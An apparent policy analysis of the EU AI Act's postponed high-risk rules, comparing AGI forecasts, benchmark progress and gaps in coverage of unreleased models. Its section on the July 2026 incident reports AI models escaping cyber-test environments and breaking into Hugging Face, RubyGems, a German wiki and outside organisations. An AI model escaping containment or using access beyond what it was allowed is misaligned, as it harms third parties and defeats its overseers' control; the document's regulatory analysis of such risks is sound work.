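The respondents differ too. AI researchers understand the technology, but few have much practice at forecasting. Superforecasters have that practice, mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within months or a few years. The AI Futures Project publishes the views of a handful of people who forecast AI full-time, and people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason to choose that job. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

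Even so, people with similar training who use the same milestone and data disagree, often about how much AI will speed up AI research. Progress could accelerate sharply if AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, but the effect will be smaller if other parts of research cannot go much faster.

The AI Futures Project used a simple version of this reasoning in August 2026. It started with "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies work. Kokotajlo's best guess was 2. He thought that uplift would have to reach about 20 for an Automated Coder, and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months.

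The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for current uplift, based on an experiment by METR. With that estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, and everything else unchanged, the forecast moves two years later, to spring 2030.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes an attempt to find the main disagreements about the effects of AI that could automate AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted those effects. Some people expect the resulting acceleration in AI progress to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. The sample was too small to show which view was more common.

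Finally, the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, while the institute's panelists could also allow for regulation, a war or a deliberate slowdown. Some of the gap between the forecasts would disappear if both groups made the same assumption.

### How likely is the milestone to arrive during the delay?

Published forecasts can give a rough idea of how much risk the postponement added. The long forecast used here is the institute's expert survey. The short one is Brendan Halstead's forecast in the AI Futures Project's August update, which gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

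Neither forecast has a figure for the dates in the AI Act. The simplest way to estimate one is to assume that the probability was zero when the forecast was made and then rose in a straight line to the first published point. The calculation for the long forecast has three steps:

1. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a 25% chance by 2039. Together that makes 20% by the end of 2039.
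2. Counting from 1 May 2026, in the middle of the survey, there are 4,992 days until then.
3. The new Annex III date, 2 December 2027, is 580 of those days away. The probability by that date is therefore 20% × 580 ÷ 4,992, or about 2.3%.

Halstead's forecast covers the 1,234 days from 16 August 2026 to 1 January 2030, and 473 of them fall before 2 December 2027. Spreading his 60% evenly over that period gives a probability of 60% × 473 ÷ 1,234, or about 23%, by that date. He published the forecast two weeks after the original Annex III date, and no Automated Coder had arrived by then, so the probability for the original date is zero.

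| Forecast | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2028 | Added by the 16-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: AGI, institute's experts | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2 percentage points |
| Short: Automated Coder, Halstead | 0% | 23% | 35% | 23 percentage points |

The last column is the chance that the milestone arrives after the old Annex III date but before the new one. For products, whose rules were delayed from August 2027 to August 2028, the chance that it arrives between the two dates is about 1.5% on the long forecast and about 18% on the short one.

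Kokotajlo's April median was public when legislators made their decision, but Halstead's forecast was not. Applied to Kokotajlo's median, the same method gives a 7% chance of an Automated Coder by the old Annex III date and a 37% chance by the new one. Someone who trusted his forecast in May 2026 had good reason to think the delay could matter.

The straight line is a guess that considerably affects the results. AGI may be less likely to arrive next month than in a given month ten years from now. If the monthly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the probability by December 2027 falls to 0.3% on the long forecast and 9% on the short one. If a milestone not yet reached instead has the same chance of arriving each month, the probabilities are 2.6% and 30%. Multiplying the experts' median answers, as in the first step, is also an approximation, because the medians may come from different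 people.

More importantly, the two forecasts are about different milestones. AI that writes all of a company's software may still be poor at managing a hospital or advising a client. Much of the gap between 2.3% and 23% therefore comes from the difference in milestones rather than from disagreement.

The November forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work is closer to the institute's definition. It gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, or about 32% to 60% by 2 December 2027 if the probability rises at a constant rate. That is at least ten times the experts' figure for a similar milestone, although the experts answered in the spring, before METR's new estimate. The published numbers don't go past 2027, so they don't cover August 2028.

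### How fast did AI actually improve?

METR measures AI capability by "time horizon". It estimates how long a skilled person would need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model achieves a given success rate. A two-hour horizon at 80% means that the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon at 50% success had doubled around every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over sixteen months, the length of the delay for Annex III, the horizon would become five times as long at the historical rate and twelve times as long at the 2025 rate.

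The horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the institute began its survey on 20 April 2026. The panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, the day after negotiators agreed on the Omnibus, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Forecasters were still filling in the survey, and the horizon had already risen by most of the increase they expected for the whole year.

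The experts' median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon doubled every 135 days from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in November 2026, or in February 2027 at the slower historical rate. Mythos was above Anthropic's longer-term trend, so the real date could be later, but the experts' median already looks late.

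Progress on paid work was even faster. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the postponement, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The increase took about thirteen months, less time than the Annex III delay. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects, so it was well short of the institute's AGI.

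AI also improved quickly at Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic subjects. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. This comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because Fable 5.2 could use tools. An exam score is also weaker evidence about the milestones in the forecasts than performance on paid projects, since a professional's job involves much more than answering difficult questions.

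### Which forecasts were too slow or too fast?

Recent forecasts of specific capabilities mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but also underestimated it.

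The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In the institute's first results, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

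Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This was higher than most forecasts on the institute's panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but not by much. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on what they could measure was at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026.

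Even *AI 2027* underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In its scenario, the largest AI company had annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion.

According to Todd, company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Some forecasts of very fast progress also failed. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but it could not.

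Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. AI's capabilities are distinct from its effects on society, so a forecast of fast AI progress could be right even if ordinary workplaces change slowly.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since in March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But many of the forecasts he checked have clear numerical results, and his own were among those that predicted slower progress than occurred.

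Nobody can yet score the forecasts of AGI itself. An expert who was wrong about mathematics could still be right that AI will take decades to match professionals in every occupation, because real jobs involve long projects, missing information and other people. But forecasters who underestimated almost every capability they could be tested on have probably underestimated this one too. The 2.3% chance of AGI by December 2027 seems too low, although the forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may overstate its chances.

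## What would the timetable leave uncovered if short timelines are right?

The EU postponed its rules on some of the ways companies use frontier AI models (the most capable ones), such as screening job applicants. The rules for models with systemic risk already applied, and legislators left them alone, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Critics of the postponement sometimes say, wrongly, that the EU delayed its rules on frontier AI itself. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* gives the right dates for high-risk systems, but it describes the AI Act as "the law being postponed", so a reader could easily conclude that nothing in the Act applied yet.

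The distinction matters to people with short timelines because most of what they fear comes from the models themselves. For them, the largest gap in the Act is that it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company is testing or using but has not released. This gap has little to do with the Act's dates.

### Which rules cover which risks?

Forecasters with short timelines worry most about people losing control of AI, attackers using it to break into computers, and AI taking over the research that produces better AI.

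| Risk | Model rules, since August 2025 | High-risk rules, from December 2027 | Outside both, or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Provider must assess and reduce the risk | Human oversight of AI in listed uses, such as hiring | Models that a company never releases |
| Cyber misuse | Provider must assess and reduce the risk, and protect the model from theft | Security of AI that keeps power or water supplies safe | The attackers, and copies of open models they have already downloaded |
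| Automated AI research | Covered only as a source of systemic risk | None | Research that a company does with its own unreleased models |

In Recital 110, legislators included loss of control among the systemic risks, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce such risks. Those duties concern the model, but much of the danger would come from agents, which other companies often build on top of it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents. The Act treats an agent like any other AI system, so its provider's duties depend on the job it does.

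An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider must build it so that people can oversee and stop it. A coding agent that runs programs and changes a company's software is not on the high-risk list. It falls under the light transparency rules, and under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code ends up in certain products. Yet a coding agent that acted against its users' wishes could probably do more damage than one that ranks candidates. The postponement changed nothing for coding agents, because the high-risk rules would not have applied to them anyway. Keeping them under control depends largely on the company that made the model and the company that uses the agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026.

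Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 12 September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be between March and September 2027, before the high-risk rules start, though those rules would do little to stop an attacker. The relevant duties are in Article 55, which already applies and which the Commission can already enforce.

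The high-risk rules could help the victims, however. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity, and providers of such AI will have to make it resistant to attack. If Amodei's forecast is right, that duty would start a few months too late. But other EU laws, including the NIS2 Directive on the security of essential services, already require many operators to protect their networks.

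The Act does least about automated AI research. Recital 110 mentions the risk of models "training other models", and a provider would have to consider this when it assesses systemic risk, but Annex III does not cover automated AI research. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented recent developments in the automation of AI research at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company that had one would have a strong reason to use it in its own laboratory before selling it to competitors.

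### Use inside a company before release

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), has a similar exclusion.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it to others in the EU. "Putting into service" is broader, because it includes a company's own use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, the exemption covers training a model and improving it afterwards, and ends once the company starts using the finished model internally.

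Apollo Research acknowledges a difficulty with this. The Act refers to putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it refers only to placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that using its own model internally never triggers the model rules. The definition of putting into service is also limited to use in the EU, and the leading laboratories do much of their research in the United States.

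The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission treats using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that answers its European customers' complaints with an unreleased model would probably meet that test.

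It is harder to say whether a company that uses an unreleased model to design the next one would meet the test. The company could argue that its current products would work just as well without this research. The Commission could answer that the company sells new models and could no longer make them without the unreleased one. The Commission's argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover a model because it stays in-house, and considers the question especially important for AI that can create new versions of itself.

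The Commission interprets the Act broadly. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading has good support in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Evaluating a model only after release would also defeat much of the purpose.

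But this interpretation works better for models that are released than for those that are not. If a company trains a model in January and releases it in June, the Commission can say that the duties covered the whole period. If the company never releases it, the model may not legally count as a "general-purpose model", and then no duties would apply. In January the company may not yet know whether it will release the model. A company that wanted to avoid the rules could also keep its strongest model in-house and sell only weaker ones made with its help.

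Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to assess and manage risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover.

Constantin reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" outside evaluators, who would have desks, badges and nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, and who could publish what they find. Constantin remarks that much of what Amodei wants has been EU law since 2025. That is true of adversarial testing and incident reports, but Article 55 does not require companies to have outside evaluators in the building. Those evaluators could see an unreleased model whether or not it fell within the EU's legal categories. The drawback is that Anthropic can withdraw its promise.

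### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the AI Office. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

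Other companies had similar accidents. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

Enforcement was unclear partly because of timing. The break-in came only days before the Commission's powers began on 2 August, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can act now on a missing training summary, because that breach continues until the company publishes one. A break-in that ended in July is a weaker basis for a fine, although the Commission can still ask whether the company's current safeguards are adequate.

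The bigger doubt was whether the Act applied, since the models were being tested and the one with the largest role had never been released. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing out of the Commission's reach. That exemption, in Article 2(8), does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, so this exception may not apply even though Hugging Face's servers were involved.

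Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how the AI Office may use its powers over a model before its release. He attributes this to the Act's origins as product legislation. The Act is built around the moment of sale, which makes it awkward to apply to a product that causes damage before then.

The Commission has nevertheless acted as if the Act covers at least some of these cases. In May, OpenAI models escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required, which implies that an incident during testing can be reportable. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable too, but that future incidents may not be.

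What a company must report depends mostly on the damage. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets deadlines to match:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*
- five days for cybersecurity breaches
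- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The last two deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which describes a case that fits none of the deadlines well. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki but stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The company reported the incident anyway. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

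Under the code, a report on a serious incident should include related patterns such as near misses, but a near miss with no connection to a serious incident can go unreported. This gap is a serious weakness for loss of control, because a model's harmless escape may be the best warning a regulator gets.

The Commission's power over internal models is also uncertain. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". An internal research model has no customers to recall it from. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin said a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the code, and perhaps require them to restrict a model's internet access until they have fixed its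 safety problems.

The Commission's most practical route may be through the models that laboratories already sell in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk there, and they probably use many of the same people and safeguards for the models they don't release. If an escape reveals poor security in a laboratory, the Commission can ask what this means for the models on sale, whether or not the Act covers the one that escaped. It could not put this kind of pressure on a laboratory that sold nothing in the EU.

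### The case that the gap is serious

Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who criticised the level of enforcement, also thinks the Commission's way of working does not suit such a fast-changing technology. Uuk reports that Voss made these comments after the summer's hacking incidents and accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability since the start of its term. Some other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

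Liability would shift some of the enforcement from regulators to victims, who could sue without waiting for the AI Office. But Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If that defence worked for AI, a company might avoid liability because its model had escaped. Gori asks whether courts and regulators should look instead at what the company did to prevent the escape.

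The New York Times reached a similar view of regulators on 27 September, after more than 20 interviews. As Uuk summarises the report, AI has made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever. The report describes the AI Act, once a model for other countries, as a cautionary tale, and says fears about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money have slowed it. It also says it is unclear how enforcement applies to the Hugging Face incident. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because stricter rules could be costly if other countries did not follow.

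Both criticisms are fair, but they mostly don't concern the postponement. If legislators had kept every original date, the AI Office would have had the same small safety team, and the status of a model under test would have been just as unclear. The New York Times also criticizes the EU for delaying the high-risk rules, which is a separate failing that affects different people.

High-risk systems that go on sale before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the postponement gives companies more time to release exempt systems. Soares' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, calling this a "loophole". He expects companies to rush out the riskiest systems in particular, because those have the most duties to avoid. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory,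 a group that monitors lobbying, also predicted a race to market before the end of 2027.

They were speaking in April 2026, before the Omnibus passed, and they described an incentive rather than anything companies had yet done. Companies already had the same incentive to beat the original date of August 2026, and the delay gave them sixteen more months to do so. Some customers will also want a product that already complies, since a bank that expects to use a system for years has little interest in arguing over whether an update has ended the system's exemption.

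Short timelines make the argument stronger. In 2025 a typical hiring program might have sorted CVs for a recruiter to read. By late 2027 an agent may be able to write the advertisement, interview the candidates and reject most of them. If so, employers would first hand over the whole decision during the extra months, and the exemption would cover systems that do much more than those legislators had in mind in 2021. EU data protection law restricts fully automated hiring decisions, but it does not require the agent's provider to test it for bias before selling it.

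### The replies

Defenders of the delay say that the rules may protect no one if they apply before the standards are ready. DIGITALEUROPE warned of a "compliance cliff" in August 2026, when companies would have faced the full set of duties without the standards and guidance that explain them. Careful companies might then have withdrawn useful products while careless ones kept theirs on the market.

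Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, disputes that the law needs standards before it can apply. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she writes that standards are important for a smooth start, but companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does need national enforcement, and she considers the member states' delays in providing it the more substantial problem. This strengthens the case for postponing the rules in one respect, since a rule that nobody enforces may protect very few people. It also makes the postponement harder to excuse, because the governments that voted for it had caused much of the problem.

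The original date might have protected people from some agents even without standards. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways its provider cannot trace. Under the original timetable, companies could not lawfully have sold a new hiring agent of this sort from August 2026, but the postponement allows them to do so until December 2027. Later standards may not solve the problem either. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, expected the technical standards to fall short on risks from agents.

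Another reply, which is largely right, is that nobody designed the high-risk duties for frontier risk. The Commission drafted them in 2021 with CV-sorting and credit scoring in mind, and a company can follow all of them without learning whether the underlying model could attack a power grid. The duties do partly address frontier risk by covering the security of AI in critical infrastructure and human oversight of agents in listed uses. The delay would still matter little to someone worried only about loss of control at a leading laboratory.

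People with long timelines can add that sixteen months is a short delay. On the expert survey used earlier, it raised the chance that AGI arrives before the Annex III rules by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for an Automated Coder on the short forecast from August 2026. But this argument counts only the risk from future AI. A flawed program that rejects an applicant in 2027 does the same harm whenever AGI arrives.

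Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she writes that the Act's real faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The standards have to work across sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits a hospital may mean little to a school. Few assessment bodies are qualified under several laws at once. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may still not know in December 2027.

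Raposo does not want less protection. She praises the ban on nudification systems for targeting a specific problem, and wishes legislators had written the rest of the Omnibus the same way. In her view, complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with them, and do not necessarily protect fundamental rights better.

Her criticism of the delay is convincing but limited. Starting the rules later won't fix them if they are badly designed, but the extra time is useful if the standards and authorities are ready by the end of it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standards bodies have taken exceptional measures to finish and are aiming for late 2026. She is less convincing on the threshold for systemic risk. She objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model has crossed 10^25 operations, but those developers are the ones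 who most need to know.

### Which disagreements depend on forecasts?

Forecasts matter most for how urgently the EU needs to settle the status of in-house models. If AI that can replace researchers is decades away, the Commission can test its interpretation in a few cases, wait for the EU's courts to rule, and ask legislators to rewrite Article 2(8) if it loses. If a company could have such a system in 2027, there is no time for those steps. The original Act took more than three years to become law, and even the hurried Omnibus took eight months. A proposal published today that moved as fast as the Omnibus would become law in August 2027.

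Voss's complaint about the Commission's working methods matters more if AI advances quickly. A regulator that takes a year over a case is slow but useful if models change gradually, and much less useful if the company has replaced the model several times before the case ends. Faster progress would also add to the rush to market, because more capable AI would give companies more high-risk products to launch before December 2027.

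Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. A court could not use an estimate of when AGI will arrive to decide whether an escape from a test environment counts as "testing". Raposo and Caroli could agree on every date and still differ over whether the high-risk requirements are too demanding or the member states have done too little. People could also still disagree about whether it is fair to judge two applicants under different rules because one employer bought its software earlier, which is a question about justice that already arises with today's software.

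A shared belief in short timelines might deepen disagreement over how strictly to regulate AI. Von der Leyen's commissioners hesitate to regulate more strictly in case other countries do not follow. If they came to think transformative AI was two years away, some would want tighter control at once, while others would fear that Europe had two years left to catch up and would want fewer rules.

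## Could the dates have been tied to capability forecasts?

EU legislators did not cite a capability forecast for any date in the AI Act, but EU policy does use forecasts elsewhere. The Commission's president used one in 2025 to argue for a more flexible budget, and the Code of Practice calls for companies with the most capable models to forecast when those models will become more dangerous. Legislators could have tied the dates to such forecasts, or to tests of what AI can already do, but either approach would have created new problems.

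### Von der Leyen's forecast

In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, she presented this as the Commission's own view (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that now "we expect this to happen already next year".

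She was arguing about the EU budget, which the EU had planned in 2019 and 2020. It had allocated 90% of the money from the start, which left little for anything unexpected. If expectations about AI could shift by 24 years within about five years, that was a good reason not to fix spending so far ahead. The same reasoning applies to a law whose dates legislators set years in advance, but she did not mention the AI Act.

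The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out what the forecast was based on. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. All three run companies that gain when investors and governments expect rapid progress.

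On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, as MLex reported. They asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. In the letter's opening, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), they dismissed the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also thought she had damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating the remarks without independent checks.

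A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios."

The spokesperson partly retreated from von der Leyen's claim and did not defend the year she had named. "Approach human reasoning" is vaguer than "human-level AI", so the spokesperson could deny the second without fully withdrawing the first.

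Nine days after the letter, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Under the proposal's readiness trigger, their start date could vary only with how quickly standards were written.

### Do such forecasts mislead policy?

A week later, Shrishak and Birhane, two of the researchers behind the letter, developed its complaint in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). They argue that the executives' speculation had already got into official plans. In its AI Continent plan, for example, the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Another strategy encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

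Shrishak and Birhane conclude that policymakers should stop talking about AGI and superintelligence, and they point to the money and electricity involved. The Commission's generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, which the Commission paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. By the time Shrishak and Birhane made this argument, more than 200 people had signed the letter.

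The year von der Leyen named is almost over. She never defined "approach human reasoning", so nobody can strictly say whether she was right. AI still does worse than professionals on most freelance projects. But in 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, which most researchers had thought was decades away. Her forecast was much closer to what happened than the old forecast of 2050.

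The executives' financial interest was a good reason to check their forecasts, but it did not make them wrong. When Todd compared past forecasts with results, company leaders had usually been too optimistic by months, while experts and superforecasters had mostly been too pessimistic. If the Commission had ignored everyone with a stake in AI, its forecasts would have been more independent but less accurate on specific capabilities. It would have done better to compare several groups' records and ask each group exactly what it was predicting.

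Part of Shrishak and Birhane's argument still holds. Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't show that a chatbot for Commission officials is worth €7 million, or that an organisation should prefer AI to a simpler solution. They were also objecting to forecasts that officials used to promote AI. Such forecasts can equally support regulating AI sooner. If the Commission had believed von der Leyen's forecast, it would have had a reason to ask whether a sixteen-month delay was wise.

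She was still stressing the speed of progress at the G7 summit in June 2026, where she described AI as developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

### The forecasts that companies owe the AI Office

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains a more careful kind of forecast. Its safety and security chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) is for providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.

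The framework must divide the main risks, such as cyber offence and loss of control, into tiers. The company chooses the tiers, but it must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyber offence. At Tier 2, a model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well defended target. At Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well defended critical systems without human help.

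Measure 1.1 of the code then calls for "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and a company may use surveys, aggregate forecasts or estimates produced with other providers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose highest-tier model is at Tier 2 could estimate a 20% chance of having a Tier 3 model by June 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028 (these numbers are invented).

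Other parts of the chapter deal with future development too. When a company reports on a model, it must describe how it plans to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. At least once a year, it must check whether its framework suits the way it expects to build and use models over the following twelve months. While people are using its models, it must also use its best efforts to collect information for the timeline estimates.

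The estimates do not trigger any legal duty, but they can show what a company foresaw. Under Measure 4.2, if a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before it goes further with developing, selling or using that model. A company that privately expects a Tier 3 model in three months would struggle to justify having prepared nothing.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk and so have nothing to estimate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese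 companies on the first list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, but the Act itself does not require timelines.

The public may never see the estimates. Signatories give the AI Office their complete frameworks within five business days of approving them, but they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as its public summary under the code. It sets out the tiers in some detail but gives no estimate of when a model will reach the next one. Companies already had a public template for such estimates, since the sample framework that METR (2025) released for them to copy has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

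The AI Office may therefore have forecasts that nobody outside it can compare with the public ones. The Office's forecasts come from people who know which models a company is training, information that members of a public panel usually lack. The Office could publish a combined estimate without naming companies, but there are so few providers that readers might guess which company gave which forecast.

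### How the law can already be adjusted

The AI Act provides several ways to respond to new technology without relying on a forecast. The table lists them as they appear in the 2024 Act. The Commission makes the first two kinds of change by delegated act.

| Means | What it can change | How long it takes | Can it start a duty earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on systemic risk (Article 51) | The computing threshold, and the benchmarks used to classify models | Three months for objections, or six if extended, after drafting | Yes, for models it newly covers |
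| Delegated act on Annex III (Article 7) | High-risk uses within the eight existing areas | The same | Not before 2 December 2027 |
| Yearly review (Article 112) | Nothing directly; the Commission checks Annex III and the bans | Once a year | No |
| Larger reviews (Article 112) | Nothing directly; new areas for Annex III by 2 August 2028, the whole Act by 2 August 2029 | Every four years after that | Only through a new law |
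| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The Commission's attention to a particular model | No set time | Yes, if the Commission then designates the model |

The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. With drafting, the process could easily take most of a year. The Commission may also wait a long time before it starts, as it has with the computing threshold.

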